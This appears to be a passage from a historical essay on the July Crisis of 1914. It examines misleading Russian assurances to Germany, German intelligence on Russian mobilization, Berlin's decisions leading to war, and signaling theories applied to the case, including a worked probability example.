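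| 26 July, evening | Sukhomlinov to Eggeling | If Austria-Hungary crosses the Serbian frontier, Russia will mobilize four districts, but under no circumstances those facing Germany. | False, though perhaps sincere |
| 29 July, midday | Sazonov to Pourtalès | Russia has decided to mobilize against Austria-Hungary and will announce it within hours. | Literally true but misleading |
| 29 July | Sazonov to Pourtalès | Russia is doing nothing whatever against Germany. | False |
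| 29 July, 3 p.m. | Yanushkevich to Eggeling | Up to this hour the army has not called up one man or one horse anywhere. | Literally true but misleading |
| 29 July, 3 p.m. | Yanushkevich to Eggeling | Russia does not intend to mobilize on the German frontier. | False |

Sazonov's guarantee of 26 July was correct, and he admitted that Russia was preparing. But Pourtalès could not have guessed from "certain military preparations" that both lists of measures were in force, on the German border as well as the Austrian one.

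Sukhomlinov spoke to Eggeling that evening because Sazonov had asked him to calm the attaché. Bülow calls Sukhomlinov's statements untrue because mobilization in southern Russia had already begun on 26 July, but here he is repeating the false report about Kiev and Odessa as fact eight years later. Sukhomlinov's remark about reservists is more questionable. It left out the men already in uniform for training, and if the prisoners' accounts of reserve regiments were true, it was also literally false.

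His promise about the German frontier matched the plan the ministers had approved two days earlier, so he may have meant it. But that plan was about mobilization, and preparations on the German frontier had already begun. A listener who took the promise to describe what Russia was doing there would have been badly misled.

Russian assurances were harder to excuse by 29 July. When Sazonov assured Pourtalès that Russia was doing nothing against Germany, Russian infantry had been at Wirballen for two days. He may have seen such troops as a precaution that was not "against" anyone, but the Germans had no reason to understand the word that way. Grunelius sent a telegram at seven that evening (printed in Dirr) reporting both Sazonov's repeated denials of any warlike intention and the embassy's information that preparations were under way towards the German frontier.

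Yanushkevich's conversation with Eggeling at three that afternoon is the most notorious of these exchanges. The chief of staff said that the war minister had instructed him to confirm that everything remained as it had been three days before, and gave his word of honour "in the most solemn form" that no call-up had taken place. Bülow writes that Yanushkevich had the tsar's order for general mobilization in his pocket. That detail may be wrong, since the hour of the signature is uncertain, but the assurance was misleading either way because Yanushkevich's own office was preparing general mobilization.

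Helfferich's wartime German tract, *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, cites a French diplomatic document with another version of the pledge, in which Yanushkevich gave his word that Russia's mobilization was aimed solely at Austria-Hungary. This differs from the statement that nobody had yet called up a man or a horse, but he could have said both in one conversation. In either version, he was telling the German attaché that Germany had nothing to fear from Russian mobilization, a few hours before he expected to send an order that covered the German frontier.

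Eggeling reported that, given the many positive reports of call-ups, he had to regard the conversation as an attempt by Yanushkevich to mislead him about the extent of Russia's measures. He was right, but partly for the wrong reason. He was thinking of reservists, and on that subject the general was probably close to the truth. Neither Eggeling nor Berlin knew about the order.

### What a friendly power heard

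Sir George Buchanan, the British ambassador in St Petersburg, had an easier task than Pourtalès because Britain had settled its main imperial disputes with Russia in 1907 and Sazonov wanted it as an ally. Young recounts in *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis* that on 25 July Sazonov told Buchanan that the government had drafted a mobilization order and that "preliminary preparations for mobilization" would begin at once. Buchanan replied that if Russia mobilized, Germany would give it no time to finish and would probably declare war at once. Sazonov told Pourtalès less when they spoke the next day.

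McMeekin has criticized Buchanan for failing to report Russia's military steps clearly on 26 and 27 July, but Young finds the criticism unfair. On 26 July Buchanan reported the emergency security measures in St Petersburg and Moscow, which the Germans had also noticed. He wrote that the measures were ostensibly meant for strikes, but that the strikes were practically over and the measures were doubtless connected with mobilization. By 27 July British newspapers were reporting that Russia was mobilizing five corps, and the German General Staff received a similar rumour that day. The figure was wrong, so false reports reached even a country on good terms with Russia.

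On 28 July Sazonov told Buchanan that Russia would order mobilization against Austria-Hungary on the day Austrian troops crossed the Serbian frontier, the same condition Sukhomlinov had given Eggeling. So up to this point Russia was telling its friends and its likely enemy much the same thing about mobilization, and differed mainly in how frankly it described the preparations to each.

On 29 July Buchanan reported the partial mobilization. Sazonov told him that Russia had avoided a general one so as not to provoke Germany. Buchanan's telegram did not mention a secret general mobilization, which a Russian official mentioned to the French ambassador that night. Young thinks Sazonov may have misled Buchanan, or may himself have been unsure what the government would do. Deceiving Buchanan would have made sense, since Britain had not promised to fight and might have objected.

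Buchanan was slowest to report the most important news, Russia's general mobilization. His telegram reached the Foreign Office at 5.20 p.m. on 31 July, nearly a day after the order, although notices had been up in St Petersburg since four that morning. London had already heard from the Germans. The British military attaché did not report the mobilization until the afternoon of 1 August. The editors of the official British documents suggested that a clerk had misdated Buchanan's telegram and that it was delayed on the way. Young is not convinced, because another telegram from St Petersburg arrived the same morning. By then the news was public and Buchanan could have sent it without a cipher.

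The Italian historian Luigi Albertini raised the possibility that the British and French representatives had agreed to keep quiet. The French ambassador was also late, and at seven that evening the French prime minister told the German ambassador that he knew nothing of a Russian general mobilization. The historian William Jannen thought that Buchanan never moved fast. Young takes a position between these two, arguing that after about 28 July Buchanan no longer expected peace and became more interested in defending Russia's conduct than in reporting it promptly. The delays do not prove a conspiracy, but they left the British government dependent on Germany for news of Russia's mobilization.

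### The night of the red posters

The Germans learned of the general mobilization from many places at once. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* lists the reports received by noon on 31 July. Border guards' houses near Słupca had been burning since ten the previous evening. At two in the morning somebody blew up the railway bridge at Granica, where the Russian line met the Austrian one. Three border guard brigades marched off during the night. Unlike on 27 and 28 July, the guard was leaving along most of the frontier and destroying its own quarters.

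The posters were even better evidence. During the night red notices went up in Mława, opposite East Prussia, calling up every class of reservist, although people there thought the order applied only to their province. Other observers found posters in Herby, near Silesia, and in Włocławek on the Vistula. A German official from Goldenau had a written mobilization order at Rajgród at seven that morning. There were reports of announcements in Grajewo at midnight and in Białystok at 5 p.m. on 30 July. The Białystok time is an hour before Dobrorolsky's office sent the order, but Russian clocks ran about an hour ahead of German ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

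Pourtalès telegraphed confirmation from St. Petersburg that Russia had ordered general mobilization of the army and fleet, with 31 July as the first day. His message reached Berlin by noon, at least five hours before Buchanan's reached London. More detail came in that afternoon. There were now notices everywhere, red for reservists, blue for the first class of the militia and white for horses.

*War Premeditated?* describes some scepticism in Berlin when the first news arrived. The scepticism was reasonable after so many false reports of mobilization since 26 July. The three corps commanders in East and West Prussia were not surprised. One of them, General Hermann von François, had ridden a long way along the frontier. On the morning of 30 July he sent a telegram from Memel to his wife, who was on holiday, warning her in code that the "music" was about to start. He was right, although Nicholas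 did not decide until that afternoon.

The worst error was Eggeling's belief that Kiev and Odessa had begun to mobilize, but Trumpener argues that he can hardly be blamed for it, since the French attaché thought so too. The rest of the evidence suggests that the German service did fairly well at reporting what its people could see. They found the covering force within a day, followed the border guard in both directions and reported the general mobilization within hours of the first posters. But they had no source close to Nicholas, Sazonov or Yanushkevich, so they knew much more about what Russian regiments were doing than about what the Russian government had decided.

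## How German leaders acted on what they heard

German leaders kept changing their position on which of these Russian steps would make Germany mobilize. On 26 July Bethmann Hollweg threatened to mobilize over preparations aimed at Germany. A day later Jagow said that Germany could tolerate a mobilization confined to southern Russia. By 31 July Germany was demanding that Russia cancel its mobilization in the south as well.

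### The hope that Russia would stay out

Many German officials at first expected Russia to protest but do nothing. On 26 July the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, told his British colleague that Russia would keep quiet because Austria-Hungary had promised not to annex Serbian land. He added that France was in no condition to fight. The under-secretary at the Foreign Office in Berlin reasoned similarly. Sazonov had said that Russia would not remain indifferent if Austria-Hungary took Serbian territory, and the under-secretary concluded that Russia would not act if Austria-Hungary took none. This did not follow, because Sazonov had not said that annexation was the only thing Russia would oppose.

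Bethmann was less confident. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, reconstructs his thinking from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. According to the entry for 23 July, Bethmann thought that if war came, it would be because Russia mobilized in anger before anyone could negotiate. Germany would then have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. So on the day of the ultimatum to Serbia he already regarded Russian mobilization as the point where talking would end, and he was gambling that Russia would not reach it. (Riezler took no notes at the height of the crisis and summarized it in mid-August, so the diary is a better guide to the days up to 27 July than to what followed.)

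By 27 July Bethmann also feared that Britain and France would commit themselves to Russia without believing that German mobilization meant war. They might take it for a bluff and respond with one of their own.

### The warning of 26 July and Jagow's assurance

The first rumours of Russian mobilization led Bethmann to send a warning through London. He told Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, that Germany would have to take countermeasures against its will if the rumours proved true, and instructed him to ask Grey, the British foreign secretary, to restrain St Petersburg. That evening Bethmann wrote more bluntly to Pourtalès that any Russian preparations aimed at Germany would force it to mobilize, and that German mobilization would mean war.

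Taken literally, this was a threat to go to war over measures Russia had put into force that same day, on the German as well as the Austrian frontier. But Germany did not mobilize. Bethmann was trying to deter preparations that Russia was keeping secret, so Russia could hardly promise to stop them without admitting they existed.

On 27 July Jagow set a different threshold for German mobilization. He told Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, that Germany would have to mobilize if Russia mobilized against it. When Goschen asked what "against" meant, Jagow replied that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south, but would have to if Russia mobilized in the north. He added that the Russian system was so complicated that it might be hard to tell exactly where Russia was mobilizing, and that Germany would have to be careful not to be taken by surprise.

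This assurance seemed to leave room for the partial mobilization that Sazonov wanted. But the plan included Moscow and Kazan, which are not in southern Russia, and Nicholas had added the Baltic Fleet. A suspicious German officer could therefore have argued that even a perfectly executed partial mobilization broke Jagow's condition.

Jagow was hopeful when he gave it, having just heard that Sazonov wanted to talk directly to the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg also finds that Sazonov took a much softer line that day and spoke to Pourtalès of building "a golden bridge for Austria".

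Some evidence suggests that Jagow meant what he said. On 27 July the German General Staff wrongly believed that Russia had already ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa. The mistake came mainly from the military attaché, Eggeling, whose opinion Pourtalès had telegraphed to Berlin the day before. If Jagow had seen that telegram, he thought Germany was already tolerating what he described. Either way, Germany did not mobilize in response to the false report.

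The assurance lasted about two days. On 28 July Bethmann complained to the British that Russian mobilization in the south was endangering German efforts to get Vienna and St Petersburg talking. Books of Jeremiah's *British reaction to official German statement on the outbreak of war* reproduces a British reply to the German government's case. The reply treats this complaint as part of a carefully prepared argument about who mobilized first. That may be right, but Bethmann was still objecting only to a southern mobilization and did not threaten a German one in response.

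Pourtalès went further at midday on 29 July. When Sazonov told him that the partial mobilization was coming, Pourtalès answered that a mobilization against Austria-Hungary was also directed against Germany, because everyone knew what the alliance required. Bülow writes that Pourtalès had given the same warning several times in the preceding days. If so, Germany was stating a stricter position to Russia in St Petersburg than to Britain in Berlin.

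On 30 July, Jagow backed away from the assurance he had given to Goschen and to the French ambassador, Jules Cambon. When Cambon reminded him of it, Jagow replied that his words had not been a firm commitment. He said the generals were pressing him because every delay weakened the German army.

### The warning of 29 July

On 28 July the Austro-Hungarian government thought St Petersburg needed a serious warning. By Bülow's account, neither the German government nor Moltke agreed. Moltke was still calm and thought Serbia's reply had removed Austria-Hungary's reason for war.

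The government sent a warning the next day after all, because reports of Russian measures were multiplying and the first signs of French preparations had appeared. Bethmann had Pourtalès tell Sazonov that if Russia went any further with its mobilization measures, Germany would have to mobilize, and a European war could then hardly be prevented. The government gave Paris a milder warning, that French preparations would force Germany to take steps to protect itself.

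The timing of the warnings matters because it shows what Bethmann was reacting to. Bülow's account, in which Bethmann sent them before news of the partial mobilization arrived, is more convincing than Jarausch's. In the published German documents, which are in roughly chronological order, the warning to Russia comes just before Pourtalès's report of his midday talk with Sazonov. An earlier warning also fits Vandenbroeck's account, in which a German warning ended the Russian Foreign Ministry's hopes that afternoon. Jarausch writes that Moltke and Falkenhayn, the war minister, forced Bethmann to send the warnings late that night, which would make them a response to the partial mobilization.

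Bethmann was trying to stop the secret preparations. But by the time Pourtalès delivered the message, Sazonov had announced a partial mobilization, and Sazonov had good reason to think that the message's phrase "mobilization measures" included it. Two days earlier Jagow had been willing to accept a mobilization in the south, but now Germany was apparently threatening war over one.

*The First World War* describes Bethmann's approach as "almost" an ultimatum. The message had no deadline, but it combined a demand with a threat of war and offered Russia nothing in return. Russia, whose army was slower than its neighbours', would have to halt while Austria-Hungary, which had declared war on Serbia the day before, could carry on. Sazonov answered indignantly that the Austrians were to blame.

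The threat also undermined the argument for restraint in St Petersburg. If Germany was going to mobilize in any case, Russia would gain nothing by leaving the Warsaw and Vilna districts unready, and the generals' case against partial mobilization became much harder to answer. Bethmann meant the threat to slow Russia down, but it probably helped convince Sazonov that Russia had to hurry.

### Moltke's memorandum

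Moltke's memorandum to Bethmann dates from the same hours. The German documents date it 29 July, while Trachtenberg gives 28 July. Moltke may have written it on the 28th and delivered it on the 29th. The date matters somewhat because, according to Bülow, Moltke still saw no need on 28 July even for a warning.

In the memorandum, Moltke set out how a war over Serbia would spread. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would face a Russian army ready to attack, so it would have to mobilize the other half of its army. A clash with Russia would then be inevitable, and Germany would have to mobilize to save its ally. Russia would mobilize its remaining districts and say that Germany was attacking it, and France would join in under its treaty with Russia.

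By this reasoning, a Russian mobilization in the south would bring Germany into the war through Austria-Hungary's response, even if Russia moved no troops towards East Prussia. Jagow's distinction between mobilization in the north and in the south therefore had no military value for Moltke.

The weakest part of Moltke's argument is his claim that two mobilized armies must fight. In the crisis of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia both built up their forces on the Galician frontier and eventually stood down. Those were partial measures, but they show that armies facing each other there could wait, and Moltke did not explain why they could not do so again.

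Moltke complained that Russia kept saying it had not mobilized and had "thus far" called up no reservists, yet it had secretly prepared so thoroughly that it could advance within a few days of announcing a mobilization. That was true of the cavalry and covering troops near the frontier, but the main Russian armies needed about two weeks or more. Moltke knew the Russian timetable as well as anyone in Germany, so he was either exaggerating for a civilian reader or thinking mainly of early raids into East Prussia.

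Moltke ended his memorandum by writing that Germany's military situation was getting worse "by the day" while its neighbours prepared unchecked. He asked the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war with Germany. This was a narrower request than the push for preemptive mobilization that the modern editors of the English text describe.

### The night of 29 July

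News that Russia had decided on partial mobilization reached Berlin later on 29 July, sooner than the government had expected. According to Jarausch, the military leaders wanted to mobilize at once. Bethmann replied that Britain would intervene if Germany mobilized before Russia did, and Moltke and Falkenhayn gave way for the moment.

That evening Wilhelm met his civilian and military advisers at Potsdam. Jagow told a neutral diplomat the next morning that they had made no final decision and that he had by no means given up on peace. The under-secretary feared the same chain of events as Moltke, in which Austria-Hungary would mobilize fully, then Russia, then Germany, but he spoke of it as something to prevent. Bülow points out that Germany ordered no important military measures that day.

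Bethmann did make some preparations for a war in the west. *The First World War* records that Moltke had drafted a demand for passage through Belgium on 26 July. The Foreign Office now sent it to the German envoy in Brussels in a sealed envelope, which he was not to open until ordered. Bethmann also summoned Goschen and offered terms for British neutrality. Germany would take no French territory in Europe and would respect the Netherlands. It would restore Belgium's borders after the war if Belgium had not sided against it. He made no such promise about France's colonies, and his wording about Belgium suggested that German troops might march through it.

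Bethmann made this offer before he had seen a new report from Lichnowsky. In it, the ambassador said Grey had told him that Britain could not stand aside if the conflict spread to France. Jagow admitted to Goschen the next morning that Bethmann would not have made the offer if the report had arrived a few hours earlier.

On 28 July Wilhelm suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, stop there and negotiate. Bethmann passed the idea on to Vienna without much conviction, and insisted in the same message that the blame for any wider war must fall on Russia "in all circumstances". During the night of 29–30 July he sent Vienna one telegram after another. In the most forceful, sent at about three in the morning, he wrote that Germany would meet its obligations as an ally but refused to let Vienna draw it "lightly into a world conflagration" while ignoring its advice.

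Jarausch thinks Bethmann changed his approach because he now expected Britain to fight. Bülow gives more weight to the partial mobilization, which he says suddenly showed the government how serious the situation was. The order of events supports Jarausch. When Bethmann made his offer to Goschen, he knew about the partial mobilization but not about Grey's warning, and he bargained for British neutrality in a war. In the German documents, the telegrams to Vienna that Bülow lists all come after Lichnowsky's report of Grey's warning. But Bethmann had little reason to hurry unless he thought Russia was about to act, so the Russian news probably made Grey's warning more urgent.

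His telegram to St Petersburg about the partial mobilization was surprisingly mild and did not say that Germany would mobilize. He wrote that Austria-Hungary would probably respond with measures of its own, and that it was hard to say how far anyone could then stop "the rolling stones". Germany was urging Vienna to declare formally that it wanted no Serbian territory and would occupy the country only temporarily. If Vienna agreed, he expected Russia to avoid a conflict with Austria-Hungary.

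Within a single day, Germany threatened Russia over its unannounced preparations and responded to the announced mobilization with an appeal. Sazonov received both messages and had to guess which expressed German policy.

### "Five days ago"

Early on 30 July Nicholas telegraphed his cousin Wilhelm that the military measures now coming into force had been decided five days earlier, as a defence against Austria-Hungary's preparations. He probably meant this to be reassuring, since a decision taken on 25 July could not have been a reply to Wilhelm's offer to mediate.

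Wilhelm was furious. He wrote on his copy that Russia was now almost a week ahead of Germany, and that he could not continue mediating because the tsar had secretly mobilized while asking for his help. He called the request a manoeuvre to hold Germany back and declared that his work was at an end.

Wilhelm was partly wrong. On 25 July Nicholas had approved preparations but only a conditional mobilization, and the call-up in the four districts had begun just a few hours earlier. But Nicholas's sentence combined these steps, and Wilhelm did not know the regulation that separated them. Bülow made the same mistake in 1922, dating the order for partial mobilization to 25 July. Wilhelm was right, however, that Russia had been preparing in secret since before he began to mediate.

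Wilhelm's anger did not immediately change German policy. Later on 30 July, several hours after writing that his mediation was over, he telegraphed the Austro-Hungarian emperor, Franz Joseph, to urge him to accept the German proposals. Bülow also lists a new appeal from Wilhelm to Nicholas that day, but Helfferich dates it to one in the morning, which would put it before Wilhelm had read the telegram that had angered him.

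### Moltke's turn on 30 July

Moltke changed course more decisively. He had gone along with Bethmann's delay on the evening of 29 July, but during 30 July he began to press for mobilization. *War Premeditated?* connects this with reports of troops moving from Kiev and Poltava, which Section IIIb had received overnight and that morning. Trumpener thinks such reports make the generals' impatience "perhaps a bit more understandable", and they do. But the troops were heading for the Austrian frontier, so if Moltke was reacting to these reports, he was reacting to the kind of mobilization that Jagow had said Germany could accept.

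That evening, without authority from Bethmann, Moltke telegraphed his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Conrad, urging him to mobilize against Russia immediately and promising that Germany would mobilize too. At the same time, Bethmann was pressing Vienna to stop in Belgrade, so the Austro-Hungarian leaders received opposite advice from the German chancellor and the German army.

Jarausch writes that Moltke's telegram "snuffed out the last hope for moderation". It certainly weakened Bethmann's position in Vienna, but it cannot have caused Russia's general mobilization, because Dobrorolsky's office had sent that order at about six in the evening and Austria-Hungary did not order its own until the next day. It is also doubtful how much hope remained. Bülow believed that Vienna was beginning to give way on 30 July, but Jarausch writes that Berchtold refused any compromise despite urgent telephone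 calls.

Bethmann was also losing control in Berlin. He told the Prussian ministers that day that the government had lost control and "the landslide has begun". He said he would not give up on peace until Vienna had rejected his proposal. The Saxon envoy reported that the chief of staff wanted war and the chancellor was holding back. Bethmann would agree only to purely defensive measures. When the generals asked for a deadline for his decision on mobilization, he gave them noon on 31 July.

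### Why Berlin waited until noon

The deadline gave Vienna one more night to answer. It also gave Russia time to mobilize first. Bethmann wanted this because he believed Britain was more likely to stay out if Russia moved first, and because he needed the support of the Social Democrats, the largest party in the German parliament, whose voters would not willingly fight a war of aggression. One of the party's leaders, Albert Südekum, had assured him that it was planning no strikes or sabotage. Bethmann then wrote to Wilhelm that Russia must "ruthlessly be put into the wrong".

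The German historian Fritz Fischer concluded that Bethmann had no objection to war and was only waiting for Russia to take the blame. Trachtenberg objects that Fischer makes the generals look eager for war by leaving out the Russian preparations that alarmed them. Those preparations explain Moltke's hurry better than they explain Bethmann's delay. The delay is hard to interpret because Bethmann would have waited for Vienna and let Russia move first whether he hoped for a settlement or wanted a good excuse for war.

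German officials still seem not to have expected a Russian move against Germany itself. On 30 July they asked Britain only to prevent a Russian concentration on the Austrian frontier. Pourtalès's telegram confirming general mobilization reached Berlin on 31 July, shortly before the deadline ran out. Jarausch puts the confirmation at nine in the morning. Bethmann now had the Russian order he had been waiting for and stopped resisting Moltke.

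### From imminent danger to war

Wilhelm proclaimed the state of imminent danger of war early that afternoon. It was the German counterpart of Russia's Period Preparatory to War, but Germany announced it openly and expected to mobilize almost immediately.

The German government then gave Russia twelve hours to stop its military measures against both Germany and Austria-Hungary and to notify Germany that it had done so. Otherwise, Germany would mobilize. These terms appear in the German White Book, an official defence excerpted in *The July Crisis*. *A Popular History of The Great War* reports that Jagow admitted to Goschen that the demand had the form of an ultimatum. Goschen asked why Germany had made it harder to accept by including Russian measures in the south. Jagow replied that otherwise Russia could claim that its whole mobilization was directed only against Austria-Hungary.

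On the same day, Germany asked France what it would do if Germany and Russia went to war. France answered that it would act as its interests required. Grey told Lichnowsky that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and Russia and France rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Jagow said he could not consider any proposal until Russia had replied to the ultimatum.

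Pourtalès delivered the twelve-hour ultimatum around midnight, so it expired at noon on 1 August. Russia did not agree to demobilize. Germany ordered mobilization at about five that afternoon, and Pourtalès handed Sazonov the declaration of war early that evening.

Germany mobilized only in response to Russia's general mobilization. The earlier partial mobilization had led to the council at Potsdam, the appeals to Nicholas and, together with Grey's warning, the pressure on Vienna. The secret measures had led to threats and made the generals increasingly impatient. That impatience helps explain why Germany gave Russia only twelve hours. After five days of Russian preparations, Moltke did not think the army could wait through another long exchange of telegrams.

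Goschen made a last attempt to change Jagow's mind. He argued that Austria-Hungary and Russia were ready to talk, and that Germany could hold back because it had entered the dispute only as an ally. Jagow answered that all would have been well if Russia had not mobilized against Germany. He said Russia could stay mobilized for months without fighting, but Germany could not allow this because its advantage over Russia's larger army was speed.

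## Why the preparations did not reveal Russia's intentions

Russia might have been taking precautions against an attack, trying to frighten Austria-Hungary into sparing Serbia, or seeking a head start in a general war it had already decided on. A government with any of these aims had good reason to recall its officers, guard its bridges and move cavalry up to the border. Berlin therefore could not have learned what Russia meant to do next from more reports of troop trains and border guards.

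Political scientists have studied this kind of problem closely, often with July 1914 in mind. Konno, in *Russia and the Causes of the First World War*, repeats a warning from the scholar Keir Lieber that several leading theories of how wars start grew largely out of this single case. If so, it is no surprise that they fit it, which is a reason for some caution, but they are still useful for working out what a German official could reasonably have inferred.

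### A precaution that looks like a threat

The best known of these ideas is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) defines it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Unlike bars on a householder's windows, armies and navies can be used to attack as well as defend. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but that fleet could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. British ministers saw the German navy as a weapon of attack and often overlooked that Germany could see theirs the same way.

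The Russian troops at Wirballen were there to protect the call-up of reservists behind them, but they could also have raided East Prussia. Even a German officer who fully understood their defensive purpose had to worry about them.

Jervis had earlier distinguished two kinds of evidence about a rival, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, he drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves to others. "Signals" are statements and gestures that a liar can produce as easily as an honest actor. "Indices" are things an actor cannot fake, or could fake only through sacrifices it would be unwilling to make. Sukhomlinov's word of honour was a signal, while the battery of guns at Wirballen was an index because Russia could not fake having guns there.

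The guns were evidence of Russia's readiness for war, but the Germans wanted to know its intentions. Even evidence that is impossible to fake cannot reveal a rival's intentions if the rival would produce it whatever those intentions were.

### Why Russia could not simply explain itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers why German leaders did not ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. He answers that each government knew things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the others did not, and had reasons to misrepresent what it knew.

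Suppose that Russia would lose nothing by promising to fight, and that the promise would lead Germany to demand less. Every Russian government, determined or not, would then make the promise, so Germany would learn nothing from it and would behave as if Russia had kept quiet. This is roughly what happened before the ultimatum. On 21 July Sazonov told Pourtalès that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. It was a fair warning, but Jagow had already written on 18 July that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Trachtenberg, in the debate published by Jervis and colleagues, cites a similar remark from the under-secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, who thought that Russians liked to threaten with the sword but not to draw it for others.

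Russia's reassurances also failed to reveal its intentions, because it would have called its measures precautions whether it was only guarding against war or wanted a few more days to prepare an attack.

Germany also hid its position. Fearon points out that Bethmann avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with Grey's proposal for a conference. Bethmann feared that revealing how firmly Germany backed Austria-Hungary would make Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

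If words are not enough, a government can try a costly signal, an action that a less determined government would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. A state can sink costs by spending money or effort that it cannot recover. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that its own people will hold it to. In Fearon's model, states never bluff with either kind of signal, but tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

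The Russian measures were weak signals on both counts. Planners had estimated that the Period Preparatory to War would cost about 50 million roubles on the western frontier. By Konno's figures, that was about a sixteenth of Russia's military spending in 1913, and a government that wanted only insurance would have paid it willingly. Such spending proves little about intentions. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, reports that Jervis rejected a later claim by Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, that nobody would spend $2 billion on strengthening nuclear weapons they had decided never to use. Jervis objected partly because the sum was small for the United States, and Slantchev agrees that some states may be too rich to prove anything by spending alone.

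The measures also did not tie Russia's hands, because they were secret. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that a mobilization exposes a government to its public and to foreign opinion unless it happens in perfect secrecy. Russia's nationalist press would have punished ministers for retreating from a public stand, but they could have ended the Period Preparatory to War without most Russians learning that it had begun. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more believable when the costs were high, but low-cost signals did no better than free ones. Participants in an experiment may judge signals differently from chancellors in a crisis, but the result fits Russia's low-cost measures.

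### Preparing to fight while sending a message

Unlike burning money, military preparations also make an army more likely to win. Slantchev (2005) builds a model around this fact in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. In the model, if neither attack nor defence has an advantage, each side's chance of victory is its own mobilized force divided by the two sides' total. Two equal armies each have a one-half chance of winning. If one doubles its force and the other does nothing, the larger army's chance rises to two thirds.

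Mobilizing improves a state's prospects in a war, so the state then has less reason to back down, even if nobody is watching. But bluffing is possible in this model, unlike in Fearon's, so an observer cannot treat mobilization as proof that the state will fight.

In the 2004 draft, it is also the case that states that care little about the dispute do not mobilize, while those that care a great deal mobilize so heavily that the opponent gives way. The wars involve the states in between, which mobilize enough to prefer fighting to retreating, but not enough to make the opponent retreat. Both sides can end up in this position, and they then fight even though they no longer misunderstand each other.

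Slantchev opens the draft with the Russian statesman Sergei Witte's remark that prudent preparation and a wise policy would prevent war "except for the gravest of reasons". The model largely supports this view, but the preparations may have created some of those reasons.

The Period Preparatory to War let Russia complete some of the work of the first days of mobilization early. This helped Russia whatever its intentions, so the measures gave Germany only weak evidence of Russian aims, even though they put Germany at a small but real military disadvantage.

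### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how weak the evidence was. No German official made such an estimate. Suppose that on 25 July an analyst in Berlin assigns probabilities to three possible Russian intentions: 0.5 to insurance, 0.3 to coercion of Austria-Hungary and 0.2 to general war. The analyst also estimates how likely Russia would be to take a given step under each intention. If Russia takes that step, the analyst updates by multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then dividing each product by the sum of all three.

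| Russia's intention | Starting probability | Likelihood of preparatory measures | Probability after seeing them | Likelihood of general mobilization | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Coercion of Austria-Hungary | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| General war | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

For the preparatory measures, the products are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.20, which add up to 0.82. Dividing 0.20 by 0.82 gives a probability of general war of 0.24, only slightly above the initial 0.2. The analyst can be certain that the measures are under way and still learn little about Russia's intentions, because a cautious Russia would probably have taken them too. Even if the likelihood of the measures under insurance is halved from 0.7 to 0.35, the probability of general war rises only to 0.31.

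General mobilization is much better evidence. Starting again from the same probabilities, general war rises to 0.83. (The analyst starts again because the likelihoods for general mobilization already allow for the preparations that would come before it.)

This result depends on the assumption that a Russia without plans for a general war would hardly ever mobilize its whole army. Konno offers some support, writing that historians increasingly believe Sazonov and Nicholas knew general mobilization would probably lead to a European war, though the evidence is circumstantial. But Russian generals wanted general mobilization largely because they thought Germany was about to attack anyway, which is a form of insurance. If general mobilization had a likelihood of 0.3 under insurance and under coercion, the probability of general war would reach only 0.45. The red posters gave Germans good reason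 to be alarmed, but they were weaker evidence that Russia had wanted war all along.

### How the price of delay lowers the threshold

Whether 0.24 is a small probability depends on how much Germany would lose by being wrong. Suppose that acting at once makes war certain and brings Germany a loss of A. If Germany waits, it may have peace and lose nothing, or it may have to fight a better-prepared enemy and suffer a larger loss, B. If the probability of war after waiting is p, the expected loss from waiting is pB. Germany does better to act at once when p is greater than A/B.

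Let A be 80. If the harm from a delayed war is 100, the threshold is 0.8. The preparatory measures are far below it, and only general mobilization, at 0.83, justifies acting. If the harm is 350, the threshold falls to 0.23, and the same preparatory measures are just enough to justify acting.

The second case supports only a limited conclusion, because the Russian measures change Germany's decision only if B lies between about 330 and 400. Below that range, the updated probability of 0.24 is too low to justify an attack. Above it, Germany would attack at the starting probability of 0.2, even without any Russian preparations.

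The measures also raised B by shortening Germany's lead, and this effect was probably more important. They therefore lowered the threshold while slightly raising the probability of war. When Moltke complained that Germany's position was getting worse by the day, he was talking mainly about B. He could have wanted to mobilize even if he was quite unsure of Russia's intentions.

Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its aims, but Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, could not. He adds that leaders respond to how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Germany had a strong army in 1914, but its leaders felt vulnerable to a few days' delay, largely because their only plan for a two-front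 war depended on having those days.

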